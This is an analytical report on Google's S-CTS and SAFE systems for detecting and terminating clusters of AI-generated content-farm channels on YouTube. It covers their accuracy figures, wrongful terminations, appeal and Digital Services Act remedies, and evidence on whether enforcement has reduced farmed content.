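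In 2026, Google researchers described two systems that evaluate channels in groups. Mathur, Liu and colleagues present the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS) in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. It looks for clusters, groups of channels probably run by the same operator or script, and terminates the clusters that publish mass-produced synthetic videos. Another Google paper describes SAFE, in which several AI agents investigate a suspicious cluster much as a human analyst would.

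### Why S-CTS uses two classifiers

S-CTS uses two classifiers. One estimates whether several channels have the same operator, and the other estimates whether they publish similar synthetic material. S-CTS treats a cluster as a target only when both are positive.

The operator classifier relies on infrastructure, meaning technical traces of the equipment and software behind an account, and on behaviour, such as when and how often the account is active. Google keeps the details secret, but academic researchers have published similar methods. Panayiotou et al. describe how researchers build a network by connecting accounts that do similar things, such as sharing the same link, and then use software to find groups of strongly connected accounts. DFRLab did something comparable by hand when it linked the 26 war-news channels. *The Infinite Slop Machine* (Neylan, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes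 two more clusters of YouTube channels with AI-generated videos about geopolitics.

The content classifier has to recognise two kitten stories as similar even if they have no sentence in common. It can do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two scripts, a common measure of their similarity is

(**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

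which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Embeddings also make comparison much faster. Mathur and colleagues mention a method called Sentence-BERT as an example, and Search Engine Journal quotes its developers as saying that it cut the time needed to find the most similar pair of sentences from 65 hours to about 5 seconds. That matters when 10,000 scripts form nearly 50 million pairs. Google uses its own algorithms, which also compare pictures and sound.

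Neither kind of evidence is very reliable alone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 793,000 TikTok videos about the 2024 US presidential election. It found accounts that replicated content semi-automatically with AI voiceovers and split screens, but similar transcripts were not an effective sign of coordination. One likely reason is that TikTok users often repeat each other's words just to join in a trend. Behaviour can mislead too. Panayiotou et al. point out that many accounts may share the same thing at the same time as part of a grassroots campaign.

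Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but misses more farm channels. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 channels belong to farm networks, and two classifiers each catch 90% of the farm channels and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Either classifier alone would flag 900 farm channels and 4,950 others, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. If the classifiers' errors were unrelated, both would flag the same 810 farm channels and about 248 others, so 77% of the joint flags would be correct. The number of missed farm channels would rise from 100 to 190.

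In practice the two classifiers' errors will be somewhat correlated. A studio that publishes one educational series in ten languages may use the same equipment, schedule and scripts for all ten channels, so both classifiers could flag it. In *The Slop Purge Has Arrived*, Louderback warns that many of the things media companies do to publish at scale also make them look like a coordinated slop factory.

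### How the language model judges a channel

Part of the content classifier works in two stages. First, software condenses a channel's frames, sound and transcripts into a short written summary. It checks for repeated storylines in the text, unusually fast or regular publishing, and visual similarities. A language model then uses the summary to classify the whole channel.

The summary of one of the kitten channels might record that it publishes several animations a day and that a parent rescues a trapped young animal in almost all of them. The language model can then recognise the formula without processing any video, which saves a lot of computing. But it can judge the channel only by what the summary includes. If the kitten learns a different French word in each episode and the summary leaves that out, a language course will look like a content farm to the model.

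This stage looks for repeated plots rather than visual faults such as distorted hands. That should keep the system working as video generators improve, because visual faults become rarer but a repeated plot can still be detected in even the most realistic video.

### Adapting to new kinds of slop

Operators change their formats often, and retraining a large language model each time would be slow and expensive. Mathur and colleagues use two cheaper methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small addition to the model, and automatic prompt optimisation rewrites the model's instructions.

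A language model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original matrix *W*₀ unchanged and add the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

A matrix in the language model GPT-3 can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If *B* has 12,288 rows and 4 columns, and *A* has 4 rows and 12,288 columns, together they contain about 98,000 numbers, so training adjusts less than a thousandth as many numbers for that matrix. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training changes it.

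When applied to selected parts of GPT-3, this method reduced the size of each saved adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original, instead of 35,000. A platform could therefore store a separate adaptation for each kind of slop and retrain one when a new video generator appears.

Automatic prompt optimisation doesn't change the model at all. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes it as a search through possible prompts, guided by how well each one performs. Google hasn't published its procedure, but *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a typical one:

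1. Run the current prompt on examples with known answers and collect the mistakes.
2. Give a language model the prompt and the mistakes, and have it write several revised prompts.
3. Test the revised prompts on different examples and keep the best one.

That evaluation used 100 to 300 examples and at most three rounds. If the classifier wrongly flags a cookery channel because every video has the same structure, a revised prompt might tell the model to ignore a shared structure when the recipes differ. Testing the new prompt on different examples is important because it could correct that mistake but cause the classifier to miss dozens of content farms.

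Both methods still need examples that someone has labelled correctly, so a person has to notice a new trend before the system can learn it. Mathur and colleagues say their results for recent generators such as Sora and Kling are limited because few large, reliably labelled datasets of such abuse exist. They expect the system to adapt quickly, but call this a hypothesis.

### Which cases reach a person

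The language model gives each channel a score for how likely it is to be synthetic spam, and S-CTS compares that score with two thresholds. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with thresholds of 10 and 95. A channel that scores 97 faces automatic enforcement, one that scores 4 leaves the process without penalty, and one that scores 60 goes to a human reviewer. Google hasn't published the real thresholds. Raising the upper threshold would reduce wrongful terminations but give reviewers more work.

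S-CTS collects evidence for a fixed period before it classifies a batch of channels. This should make its decisions more accurate, but a new farm can gain views in the meantime. The language model's decisions also expire, so the platform doesn't penalise a channel based on outdated information. Mathur and colleagues mention another mechanism to prevent accidental takedowns but don't explain it.

### Precision, recall and false positive rate

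Google's guide for software developers defines the three measures needed to read the test results:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that the system was right to flag.
- **Recall** is the share of all real violators that the system flagged.
- **False positive rate** is the share of acceptable items that the system wrongly flagged.

A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, because the system flags only the clearest cases.

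Mathur and colleagues give these results for the content classifier:

| Type of material | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| Generated sexual content and nudity | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| Generated sexual content and nudity | Approval | 88% | 95% |
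| Mass-generated shock and gore | Approval | 72% | 95% |

If 500 of 10,000 channels that publish stories read by a synthetic voice break the rules, a system with 83% recall catches 415 of them and misses 85. With 95% precision, those 415 make up 95% of the channels it flags, so it flags about 437, 22 of them wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 415 | 85 | 500 |
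| Acceptable channels | 22 | 9,478 | 9,500 |

The false positive rate is 22 ÷ 9,500, or about 0.23%. Some of the 85 missed violators still go to a reviewer because their scores are between the two thresholds. For sexual content, the same calculation gives 340 violators caught, 160 missed and about 18 acceptable channels wrongly flagged.

In the approval rows, precision is the share of automatic approvals that were correct, and recall is the share of acceptable channels that the system approved. For shock and gore, the system automatically approved 95% of acceptable channels, which greatly reduces reviewers' work. But 28% of the channels it approved were violators that a person should have reviewed, which is worrying because the researchers classify the category under child safety. The table has no row for automatic violation decisions in this category.

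The approval figures also show that the researchers didn't test the classifier on a typical selection of channels. In the worked example, approving 95% of the 9,500 acceptable channels gives 9,025 correct approvals. At 93% precision, the system would also approve about 679 violators, but only 85 violators are left after the automatic violation decisions. If both rows for voice stories come from the same test, violators must have made up at least 30% of the sample.

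That matters because precision depends on how common violators are. With 30% violators in the test sample, the published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the acceptable channels. At that error rate, the worked example would have about 175 wrongful flags instead of 22, and precision would fall from 95% to about 70%. If half of the test sample were violators, the implied error rate would be higher, and precision in the example would be only 50%. However, S-CTS concentrates on clusters that already look suspicious, where violators should be far more common than among random channels, so the test may resemble its actual use more closely than the worked example does.

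### Three accounts of the same system

Google researchers have described S-CTS in one full paper and two different abstracts with the same title. In one abstract, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that a major online video platform deployed the system and terminated 50,000 clusters containing a total of 130,000 channels in six months. The full paper leaves out those totals and refers to "test data". In the other abstract, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe an evaluation that covered six types of abuse and 16,250 candidate channels a week.

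| | Full paper | Deployment abstract | Evaluation abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify and terminate clusters | Identify and terminate clusters | Identify and triage clusters |
| Terminations | No totals | 50,000 clusters, 130,000 channels | No totals |
| Accuracy | Mostly 92% to 95% precision for automatic violation decisions | "High-precision", without a figure | False positive rate under 0.05% |
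| Work saved | Cluster checks 32% faster, content reviews 50% faster | About 83 hours; half of human reviews | Over 1,100 hours a week; investigations up to 50% faster |

The deployment abstract seems to be older. Louderback and Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026) both repeated its totals in July. Google Research's *Abhinav Mathur*, the lead author's profile page, lists the evaluation abstract three times and omits the termination figures. No version explains the differences. Google may have corrected the figures, described a later test or decided not to publish its enforcement totals.

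The deployment totals give an average of 2.6 channels per cluster. If every cluster had at least two channels, at least 70% of them had only two or three, and no more than 1,250 of the 50,000 could have been as large as DFRLab's 26-channel network. Most of the clusters were therefore very small operations, or small parts of larger ones that the system hadn't fully connected.

The 83 hours probably cover a shorter period than six months. If they represent half of the reviewing time, the whole job would have taken 166 hours, or about 12 seconds per terminated cluster, which is too short to examine several channels. The evaluation figures are more plausible. The system routed 74% of the candidates automatically, or about 12,000 a week, so saving 1,100 hours means saving about five and a half minutes per channel. A person still had to review the remaining 4,200 or so.

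With a false positive rate under 0.05%, the system would wrongly flag at most eight channels a week, even if all 16,250 candidates were acceptable. The full paper's table implies a much higher rate for voice stories, at least 1.8%. Both rates can be right, because the table covers only the content classifier, while the lower rate appears to describe how well the whole system identifies spam networks. The full paper also reports that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned, though that partly depends on who appeals.

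Google has never named the platform. Louderback sees a "near-zero chance it's not YouTube", because the researchers work at Google and the signals fit YouTube. This is very likely correct, since YouTube is Google's only video platform of that size. Outlook Respawn notes that Google hasn't confirmed it, but *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-generated company blogs, already cites the research as a description of YouTube's methods. If the platform is YouTube, S-CTS accounts for a small part of its enforcement. YouTube terminated roughly 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*, and 130,000 is about 2% of half that number.

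### SAFE, the AI investigator

S-CTS works best when the links between channels are clear, but they often aren't. Mathur, Zhao and colleagues write in *The Synthetic Gap* that the signals used to detect coordination "often have recall gaps", and that a network's videos may be too different for software to group them as repetitive. Human investigators can recognise such a network from its operators' habits, but they can't keep up with the number of cases. The Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE) is meant to automate their work.

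An AI agent called the root agent receives a suspicious cluster and gives parts of the investigation to three specialists:

- The **content agent** looks for repeated scripts and other signs of mass production. One of its models, adapted with LoRA, detects known violations. Another learns from a few examples and looks for videos that break the "spirit" of a policy without matching a known violation.
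- The **behaviour agent** examines technical traces and the timing of activity for patterns that independent people would be unlikely to produce.
- The **cluster agent** studies the connections between the channels and tries to map the whole network.

The root agent checks their reports and decides whether the cluster is a coordinated operation or a group of independent channels. For the ten kitten channels, the content agent might report the repeated rescue plot, the behaviour agent might find that all ten change format on the same day, and the cluster agent might find an eleventh channel. If the evidence isn't strong enough for a verdict, a human analyst can use the reports as a starting point.

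These reports should make SAFE's decisions easier to check than a single score would. But the three reports may not be independent evidence, because a studio's shared production process could explain all of them. Judging the "spirit" of a policy also gives the software more discretion than applying its wording, so a creator who has read the rules carefully may not be able to predict the result.

The researchers plan to measure how often SAFE agrees with human analysts, how many new kinds of abuse it finds, and how much time it saves. Agreement can be misleading if most of the clusters are abusive. If analysts judged 90 out of 100 clusters to be abusive, a program that labeled all 100 abusive would agree with them 90% of the time while misjudging all 10 innocent clusters. Finding new kinds of abuse would be useful, but it wouldn't show what share of all abuse SAFE catches, because nobody knows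 how much remains undiscovered.

No results are available for any of these measures. The researchers say early deployment "significantly accelerates" the identification of new threats, but they give no numbers. Search Engine Journal suggested that SAFE might be part of a September update against spam in search results. Rijo (2026) responded in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks* that the three-page paper dates from 28 May 2026 and never mentions Google Search.

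### Farms that cluster detection misses

The recall figures for S-CTS cover only the content classifier, and Google gives none for the classifier that finds related channels. If the related-channel classifier found 60% of the channels in farm networks and the content classifier then caught 83% of those, the system would automatically catch only about half of the channels in those networks.

S-CTS isn't designed to catch a farm that has only one channel. A single channel with 300 versions of the kitten story can't be grouped with any other channel, so there is no cluster to find. Mathur and colleagues consider this a safeguard, because it reduces the risk of penalising individual creators who are experimenting with AI. But it also protects a one-channel farm, even one with billions of views. YouTube can still refuse to pay such a farm under its rule on generic content.

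A lone reuploader has neither related channels nor synthetic videos, so platforms still rely mainly on copyright matching to find one. S-CTS may also work poorly on groups of reupload channels, because it targets networks in which synthetic material is common.

Farms that use real performers, such as the "ghost creators" network, are also difficult to detect. *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reports that YouTube acted against accounts in that network that Semafor had named earlier the same week. YouTube may already have been investigating the accounts, but they were still online when Semafor named them.

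Unrelated people who follow the same tutorial can also fill a feed with nearly identical videos. A system that correctly identifies them as independent won't group them, although viewers see much the same result as from a coordinated farm. An operator with one account each on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook does run a network, but each company sees only one of the accounts.

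## Who is penalised by mistake, and how can they appeal?

Some honest creators work off camera, use other people's footage or run several channels from one office, as content farms do, so software and hurried reviewers can mistake them for farms. Some of these mistakes have become public, but nobody outside the platforms knows how common they are.

### Legitimate creators who resemble farms

People who make their own videos without appearing in them can lose viewers even if they break no rule. Constantin reported in June 2026 that YouTube's recommendations had come to favour on-camera hosts, and that YouTube was testing a survey in which viewers rate AI slop on a five-point scale. A visible face is poor evidence of human work. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* points out that people can make voiceover explainers and ambient videos without any AI.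 The "ghost creators" farm, meanwhile, used real performers. A faceless creator who gets fewer recommendations has no specific decision to appeal against and can't easily prove the cause.

People who make commentary and compilation videos use the same clips as reuploaders, so a reviewer has to judge how much the maker added. A reviewer who skims a film essay with the sound off could miss nearly everything its maker added. Software can also confuse an original with its copy. Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* describes what happened to SplashPlate, who makes videos about competitive Pokémon. Someone reuploaded his work, YouTube's system treated his watermarked original as the stolen version, and YouTube terminated his channel.

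Studios, podcast networks and dubbing companies run visibly coordinated channels, even when their videos are plainly original. Louderback, a former chief executive of the creator convention VidCon, calls Google's system for terminating clusters of channels (S-CTS) a "HUGE red flag" for such businesses. His warning is a reasonable inference from how the system works, but he doesn't name a studio that has lost its channels this way.

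A wrongful termination can also affect a studio's other channels. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* explains that people whose channels it terminates may not use any other channel, and that this ban covers every channel in which they appear repeatedly or prominently. If YouTube wrongly terminated one podcast's channel, it could also remove the host's other shows.

Even a creator who works alone can be penalised over a false link to another channel. On 3 November 2025, YouTube terminated the channel of Enderman, who had about 380,000 subscribers. He said YouTube's software had wrongly connected him to a Japanese channel with three copyright strikes. Sportskeeda's *Why was Enderman’s YouTube channel removed* reports that another creator, Scrachit Gaming, complained of a link to the same channel.

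### Disputed terminations

CherryTube, a Korean channel about the defence industry, was about six years old and had roughly 210,000 subscribers when YouTube removed it on 5 November 2025 for spam, deceptive practices and scams. Its operator appealed but got no satisfactory answer, so the campaign group Open Net Korea asked YouTube, at the operator's request, to review the case. On 4 February 2026, YouTube told the group that the channel had not broken the policy and restored it. Open Net Korea's *YouTube Restores Channel Removed for ‘Spam and Scams’* (2026) says that YouTube never explained the mistake. The operator suspects, but cannot prove, that Indonesian viewers reported the channel in large numbers over its videos about a fighter jet and Indonesia's late payments towards it.

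The owner of Chase Car, an electric vehicle news channel, had less success. *YouTuber loses channel to AI error, wins legal battle*, by Racinowska, relates his account. In 2024, YouTube's software stopped payments to the channel because it classed the videos as reused content, and a human reviewer restored the payments after finding the videos original. That November, YouTube terminated the channel for spam and instantly rejected his appeal. He took the case to ADROIT, a dispute body in Malta, which ruled in July 2025 that the termination was wrong because YouTube couldn't point to a violation. Months later, YouTube still hadn't restored the channel, and he was filing a complaint with the Irish regulator. The human reviewer's approval covered only the payment rules, so it didn't rule out spam, but ADROIT considered the termination itself.

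Other creators got their channels back after complaining in public. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* cites Final Verdict, a film analysis channel, and The Dark Archive, a true crime channel. YouTube responded to the complaints on 13 November 2025. Its staff had spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels behind them, outside the normal process. They upheld the vast majority of the terminations and reversed "a handful", according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*.

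The channels that stayed down included some that had mass-uploaded auto-generated videos or other creators' work with minimal edits. A sympathetic post on X is therefore weak evidence that YouTube made a mistake. But the review confirms that public complaints can get a channel re-examined after its appeal has failed, which helps creators who have an audience elsewhere.

### What an overturn rate under 1% means

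Mathur and colleagues report an overturn rate of less than 1% for S-CTS. If that rate applied to all 50,000 clusters in one version of their research, fewer than 500 terminations would have been reversed. This estimate is rough because the rate and the total come from different versions, and neither version specifies whether the rate covers all terminations or only those that operators appealed. If it covers only appeals, and 5,000 operators had appealed, fewer than 50 would have won.

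In either case, the overturn rate counts a mistake only if the operator appeals successfully, so it isn't an error rate. Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 clusters, or 5%, were legitimate. If 15% of their operators won appeals, the platform would reverse 375 terminations, for an overturn rate of 0.75%, less than a sixth of the true error rate.

The error rate could also be lower than the overturn rate. YouTube judges appeals by its current policies, so it may restore a channel that broke a rule YouTube has since dropped. If 100 of the 50,000 terminations were mistakes, and YouTube reversed all 100 plus 300 correct ones, the overturn rate would be 0.8% and the error rate 0.2%.

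The test results for the content classifier suggest that mistakes could outnumber reversals. When it automatically flagged a channel for a violation, it was correct 92% to 95% of the time, so 5% to 8% of those channels were acceptable. At that rate, 6,500 to 10,400 of 130,000 terminations would be mistakes. The real number should be smaller, because S-CTS also requires evidence that the channels are related, but the published figures don't show how much smaller.

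A random audit would give a better answer. Reviewers could examine 1,000 terminated clusters mixed with approved ones, without knowing which were which. If they judged 50 of the terminated clusters legitimate, the error rate would be about 5%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Google hasn't published such an audit.

Louderback objects that the overturn rate leaves out every studio that didn't appeal, or appealed and lost. He adds that a successful appeal doesn't repair the damage to a channel's subscribers, views and recommendations.

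Google says it sets high thresholds for automatic enforcement, sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, and focuses on groups of channels instead of single uploads. These safeguards protect a lone creator who experiments with AI much better than they protect a studio. If a dubbing company's channels look both related and repetitive, the system may wrongly flag them with high confidence and never send the case to a human reviewer. The focus on groups also fails to protect a lone creator whose channel the software wrongly links to someone else's.

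### Appealing to YouTube

A creator who loses payment has much less time to appeal than one who loses a whole channel.

| | Demonetisation | Termination under the Community Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 7 days after a warning, or 21 days after suspension | One year |
| Evidence | A short video, or a case put to Creator Support | A written explanation |
| Time to a decision | 14 days | YouTube Studio shows an estimate |
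| Appeals allowed | One | One |
| If the appeal fails | Reapply 90 days after suspension | Some creators can request a new channel after a year |

YouTube gives some creators seven days' warning before it suspends them from the Partner Program. If they appeal in that time, YouTube pauses the suspension, so they keep earning while it decides. Those who don't can still appeal within 21 days of being suspended, but a decision could take 14 days and readmission up to 30 more. Waiting gives them more time to gather evidence but costs them several weeks' income.

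YouTube requires the appeal video to be new, unlisted and under five minutes long. Creators have to show how they film or edit their work, address specific parts of the policies and discuss the whole channel, not just its best videos. Those who don't appear on camera can provide a voiceover instead. A screen recording of an editing session may persuade a reviewer that the creator did the work, but it doesn't show that the channel's videos differ from one another, so a creator accused of repetition also needs examples from several of them. YouTube assesses the channel as it stands and tells creators not to delete videos before they appeal.

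To appeal a channel termination, the creator explains in writing why YouTube is wrong. If the termination was over copyright, the creator has to use the separate counter-notice process. Creators can no longer download videos from a terminated channel, so those without copies elsewhere may have little evidence to offer.

YouTube staff decide both kinds of appeal. YouTube promises that a human will review any appeal against a content decision, yet many creators reported rejections within minutes of appealing a termination. Some of these rejections may have been automatic replies to repeat appeals, since YouTube considers only one appeal per termination. That wouldn't explain a first appeal that YouTube rejected in five minutes, which is very little time for a person to examine a channel.

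YouTube doesn't appear to have published a success rate for either kind of appeal. In October 2025 it said it had upheld most appealed terminations, and Search Engine Journal quotes it as saying it reverses only "a small percentage" of enforcement actions.

### A new channel after a year

YouTube used to treat termination as a lifetime ban. In October 2025 it began a pilot that lets some creators request a new channel one year after losing the old one. They start with no subscribers, but they can reupload old videos that comply with the rules and apply for payment once they meet the usual thresholds. YouTube considers how serious and persistent the violations were. It excludes creators whose channels were terminated for copyright infringement and those who broke its Creator Responsibility policies, which cover harmful behaviour on or off the platform.

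In August 2026, YouTube still described the scheme as a gradual pilot and warned that some eligible creators might not yet see the option to apply. Creators whom YouTube terminates again get no further chance, according to PPC Land's *YouTube launches pilot program for terminated creators*.

The new channel offered by the pilot is a poor remedy for someone penalised by mistake. CherryTube's old channel was restored after a successful appeal, whereas a new one would have started without its 210,000 subscribers. The pilot is more useful to people who broke the rules and now intend to follow them.

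### What the Digital Services Act adds

Creators in the European Union have further rights under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The law covers demonetisation as well as removal, demotion and account suspension. When a platform restricts someone's payments for breaking its terms, Article 17 requires it to give specific reasons. Article 20 gives the person at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint using automation alone. Article 21 lets the person take the dispute to an independent body. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* lists demonetisation among the disputes these bodies can handle.

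Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which would cover many spam farms. A platform that wrongly put a creator in this category might therefore withhold the explanation the creator needed to challenge the decision. The German civil rights group GFF has filed a complaint arguing that YouTube's reasons are often too vague for users to contest its decisions effectively.

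Platforms reverse many of the decisions that EU users contest. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of 165 million contested decisions. Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, among complaints with a disclosed outcome. Both figures combine many platforms and kinds of decision, so they don't show a YouTube creator's chances. They are compatible with an overturn rate of under 1% for S-CTS if that rate is a share of all terminations rather than of appeals. For example, if 3% of terminated operators appealed and 30% of those won, the overturn rate would be 0.9%.

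Using an outside body usually costs the creator little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the creator wins. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the body can't force the platform to comply, but both sides must engage in good faith.

LexSofia's *Two Bans, a Channel and DSA* (2026) is a law firm's account of winning such a case for a YouTube channel about card tournaments. YouTube had blocked the channel twice for "harmful or dangerous content". Google argued that the owner didn't live in the EU, but the dispute body accepted the case, partly because the owner's registered address was in Bulgaria. The body found no evidence of harmful content and considered the loss of the whole channel disproportionate. If YouTube ignores the ruling, the owner can complain to Ireland's media regulator, as Chase Car's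 owner planned to do.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, made more than 10,200 decisions about several platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed material. When it could review the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, but most of those cases concerned posts that users wanted removed.

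Suspended accounts are especially hard to review. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms supplied enough material for it to decide fewer than 150, and it ruled for the user in 35% of those. It can often follow a link to check a video that is still online, but not a channel that YouTube has taken down.

YouTube accounted for 488 of the centre's eligible disputes. YouTube had earlier refused to share data without an agreement that protected users' privacy, according to Courthouse News, and supplied its first material after signing one. The centre has published results for reviewed suspensions on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but not YouTube. It invites creators who have lost payment to use its service, but gives no figures for demonetisation.

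## Has enforcement reduced the supply?

Nobody outside the platforms can say whether enforcement has led people to watch fewer farmed videos. To find out, a researcher would need the share of all views that go to content farms and the share of creator payments they receive, measured the same way before and after a change in enforcement. Both shares matter because a farm that YouTube demonetises may lose all its advertising income but few of its viewers.

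The number of channels removed is a poor measure of whether content farms' share of views has fallen. Suppose farms get 10 of every 100 views, and a platform terminates channels that account for two of those 10. The farms' share falls to 8% if those channels' viewers switch to ordinary videos, but stays at 10% if they switch to other farms.

AI tools also improve and get cheaper between measurements, so a rising share wouldn't prove that enforcement had failed, because the share might have risen more without it. A platform could account for this by introducing an enforcement measure in some countries first and comparing them with the rest.

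The existing feed tests can't show a trend, because Kapwing used a new YouTube account in 2025 and Forbes a long-used one in 2026. View counts for long videos have also become harder to compare. YouTube used to count a view after about 10 to 30 seconds, but since 24 August 2026 it has counted one as soon as playback begins, according to Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*. The change came six weeks after YouTube published its new guidance on generic and repetitive videos, so a farm's view count could have risen after the guidance even if people watched less of its material.

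### Kapwing's follow-up

The closest thing to a before-and-after count is from Kapwing, which rechecked the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels in January 2026. Sixteen no longer had any videos. Net Influencer reports that 11 of those had been deleted and five were still online but empty. The 16 channels had a combined 35 million subscribers, 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. About a third of the subscribers belonged to two channels, Cuentos Facinantes, which made Dragon Ball videos, and Imperio de Jesus, which made the quizzes in which Jesus defeats Satan.

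Kapwing's Liam Curtis said the removals could be a turning point, according to GizChina's *YouTube Removes Major “AI Slop” Channels After Study Reveals Billions of Views* (2026). Tubefilter, also citing Kapwing, reported that at least 18 channels had been removed but said that AI slop remained prevalent on YouTube. If the 100 channels came from Kapwing's original survey, the 16 removed channels had about 16% of the subscribers of all the slop channels Kapwing found, but only about 7% of the views.

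YouTube probably caused most of these losses, since 16 is a lot of large channels to lose in about three months. But a spokesperson confirmed only that YouTube had terminated "several" channels for spam, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*. Some owners may have deleted their own videos. Kapwing also didn't check how many large channels that don't use AI closed over the same period.

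The other 84 channels were still online with videos in January 2026, and no one appears to have published a later count. Even if all 84 had since gone, that wouldn't show that there was less slop, because the list leaves out any new channels that replaced them. A better test would be to repeat the original survey of the top 100 channels in each country and see whether the AI share is still just under 2%.

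### Channel removals for spam

YouTube removes far more channels than Kapwing's list could show. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports that YouTube removed 4,822,176 channels in a single quarter, probably the last of 2024, including 4,205,200 (87%) for spam, misleading content or scams. YouTube terminated roughly 12 million channels in 2025, or about 3 million a quarter, which looks like a fall of more than a third.

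Part of that fall may come from a change in how YouTube counts. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that, since April 2025, YouTube has counted each channel only once, even if it broke several rules. At the same time, YouTube moved some terminations for deceptive practices from the misinformation category to spam. The second change probably had little effect, because moving all 138,959 channels that YouTube removed for misinformation in the earlier quarter would have raised the spam total by only about 3%. Google doesn't say how much the first change lowered the total.

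Even with a consistent method, more removals could mean more abuse, better detection or both. The number of removals is the number of spam channels multiplied by the share YouTube catches. In this invented example, removals double from 1 million to 2 million for three different reasons:

| | Spam channels | Share caught | Removed | Left online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 million | 25% | 1 million | 3 million |
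| More abuse | 8 million | 25% | 2 million | 6 million |
| Better detection | 4 million | 50% | 2 million | 2 million |
| Some of both | 5 million | 40% | 2 million | 3 million |

The number left online doubles in one case, falls by a third in another and stays the same in the last. A drop in removals is just as ambiguous, since spammers may have given up or learned to avoid detection.

Spam also includes much more than content farming. YouTube's *Spam Policy* covers comments, links, posts and thumbnails as well as videos. The channels YouTube removed in the earlier quarter averaged only 11 videos each, so most were probably not farms with hundreds of uploads.

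The number of views videos had before removal would show whether a platform was stopping farms early or only after they had found a large audience. Google reports this for videos that YouTube removed individually, but only about 1% of those removals were for spam. It doesn't report it for the 54 million videos that went offline with their channels. Google's researchers didn't report views for the 130,000 channels terminated in clusters either, and Meta's enforcement figures count accounts rather than views.

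### Removals after press enquiries

In several well-known cases, YouTube acted only after a journalist contacted it. In October 2021, before AI video became common, YouTube removed several channels called "Fox News" or "Fox News Alert" after the fact-checking site Snopes asked about them. The channels' thumbnails falsely claimed that President Biden was dying or going to jail, according to Snopes' *YouTube Removes Verified, Unofficial ‘Fox News’ Channels That Pushed Disinformation* (2021).

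A much larger case followed in December 2025. The Guardian's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025) described a study of more than 150 anonymous channels that attacked the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, often with AI-written scripts and invented accusations. The channels had 5.3 million subscribers and had published more than 56,000 videos. YouTube removed all the channels that The Guardian reported to it.

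In August 2026, Semafor reported on channels that used AI to describe the supposed collapse of US states run by Democrats. One channel, New York Reports, claimed in a video that the bank Wells Fargo was leaving California for Florida. The video had nearly 300,000 views and combined unrelated news stories, including one about a branch closing in Iowa. YouTube removed that channel and similar ones for spam after Semafor asked about them.

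The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had also been reporting such channels. It said it had worked with YouTube since January to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed. It used YouTube's likeness protection programme, which looks for videos that show a participant's face and lets the participant request the videos' removal. A governor has staff to do this work. The programme is less useful against videos that show no enrolled person, such as one about a bank or a supermarket.

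Semafor's second investigation, published on 2 September, covered the "ghost creators" network of paid actors. Tani and Massara reported that by the following evening YouTube had terminated 20 channels, 13 that Semafor had named and seven related ones. The owners of other channels appeared to have deleted or emptied them.

Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, followed a network of political video channels for months. The network hired real actors to read its AI scripts, which may have helped the channels avoid AI labels, but Riddance AI's researchers still noticed repeated music and text. Ten channels used the same piece of music, seven used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and two shared 304 passages of script, according to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*.

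These cases don't show that YouTube usually waits for journalists. If YouTube removed 90 of 100 farm networks within weeks without announcing it, journalists could investigate only the remaining ten. Every removal they reported would then follow an enquiry, even though YouTube had found most of the networks itself.

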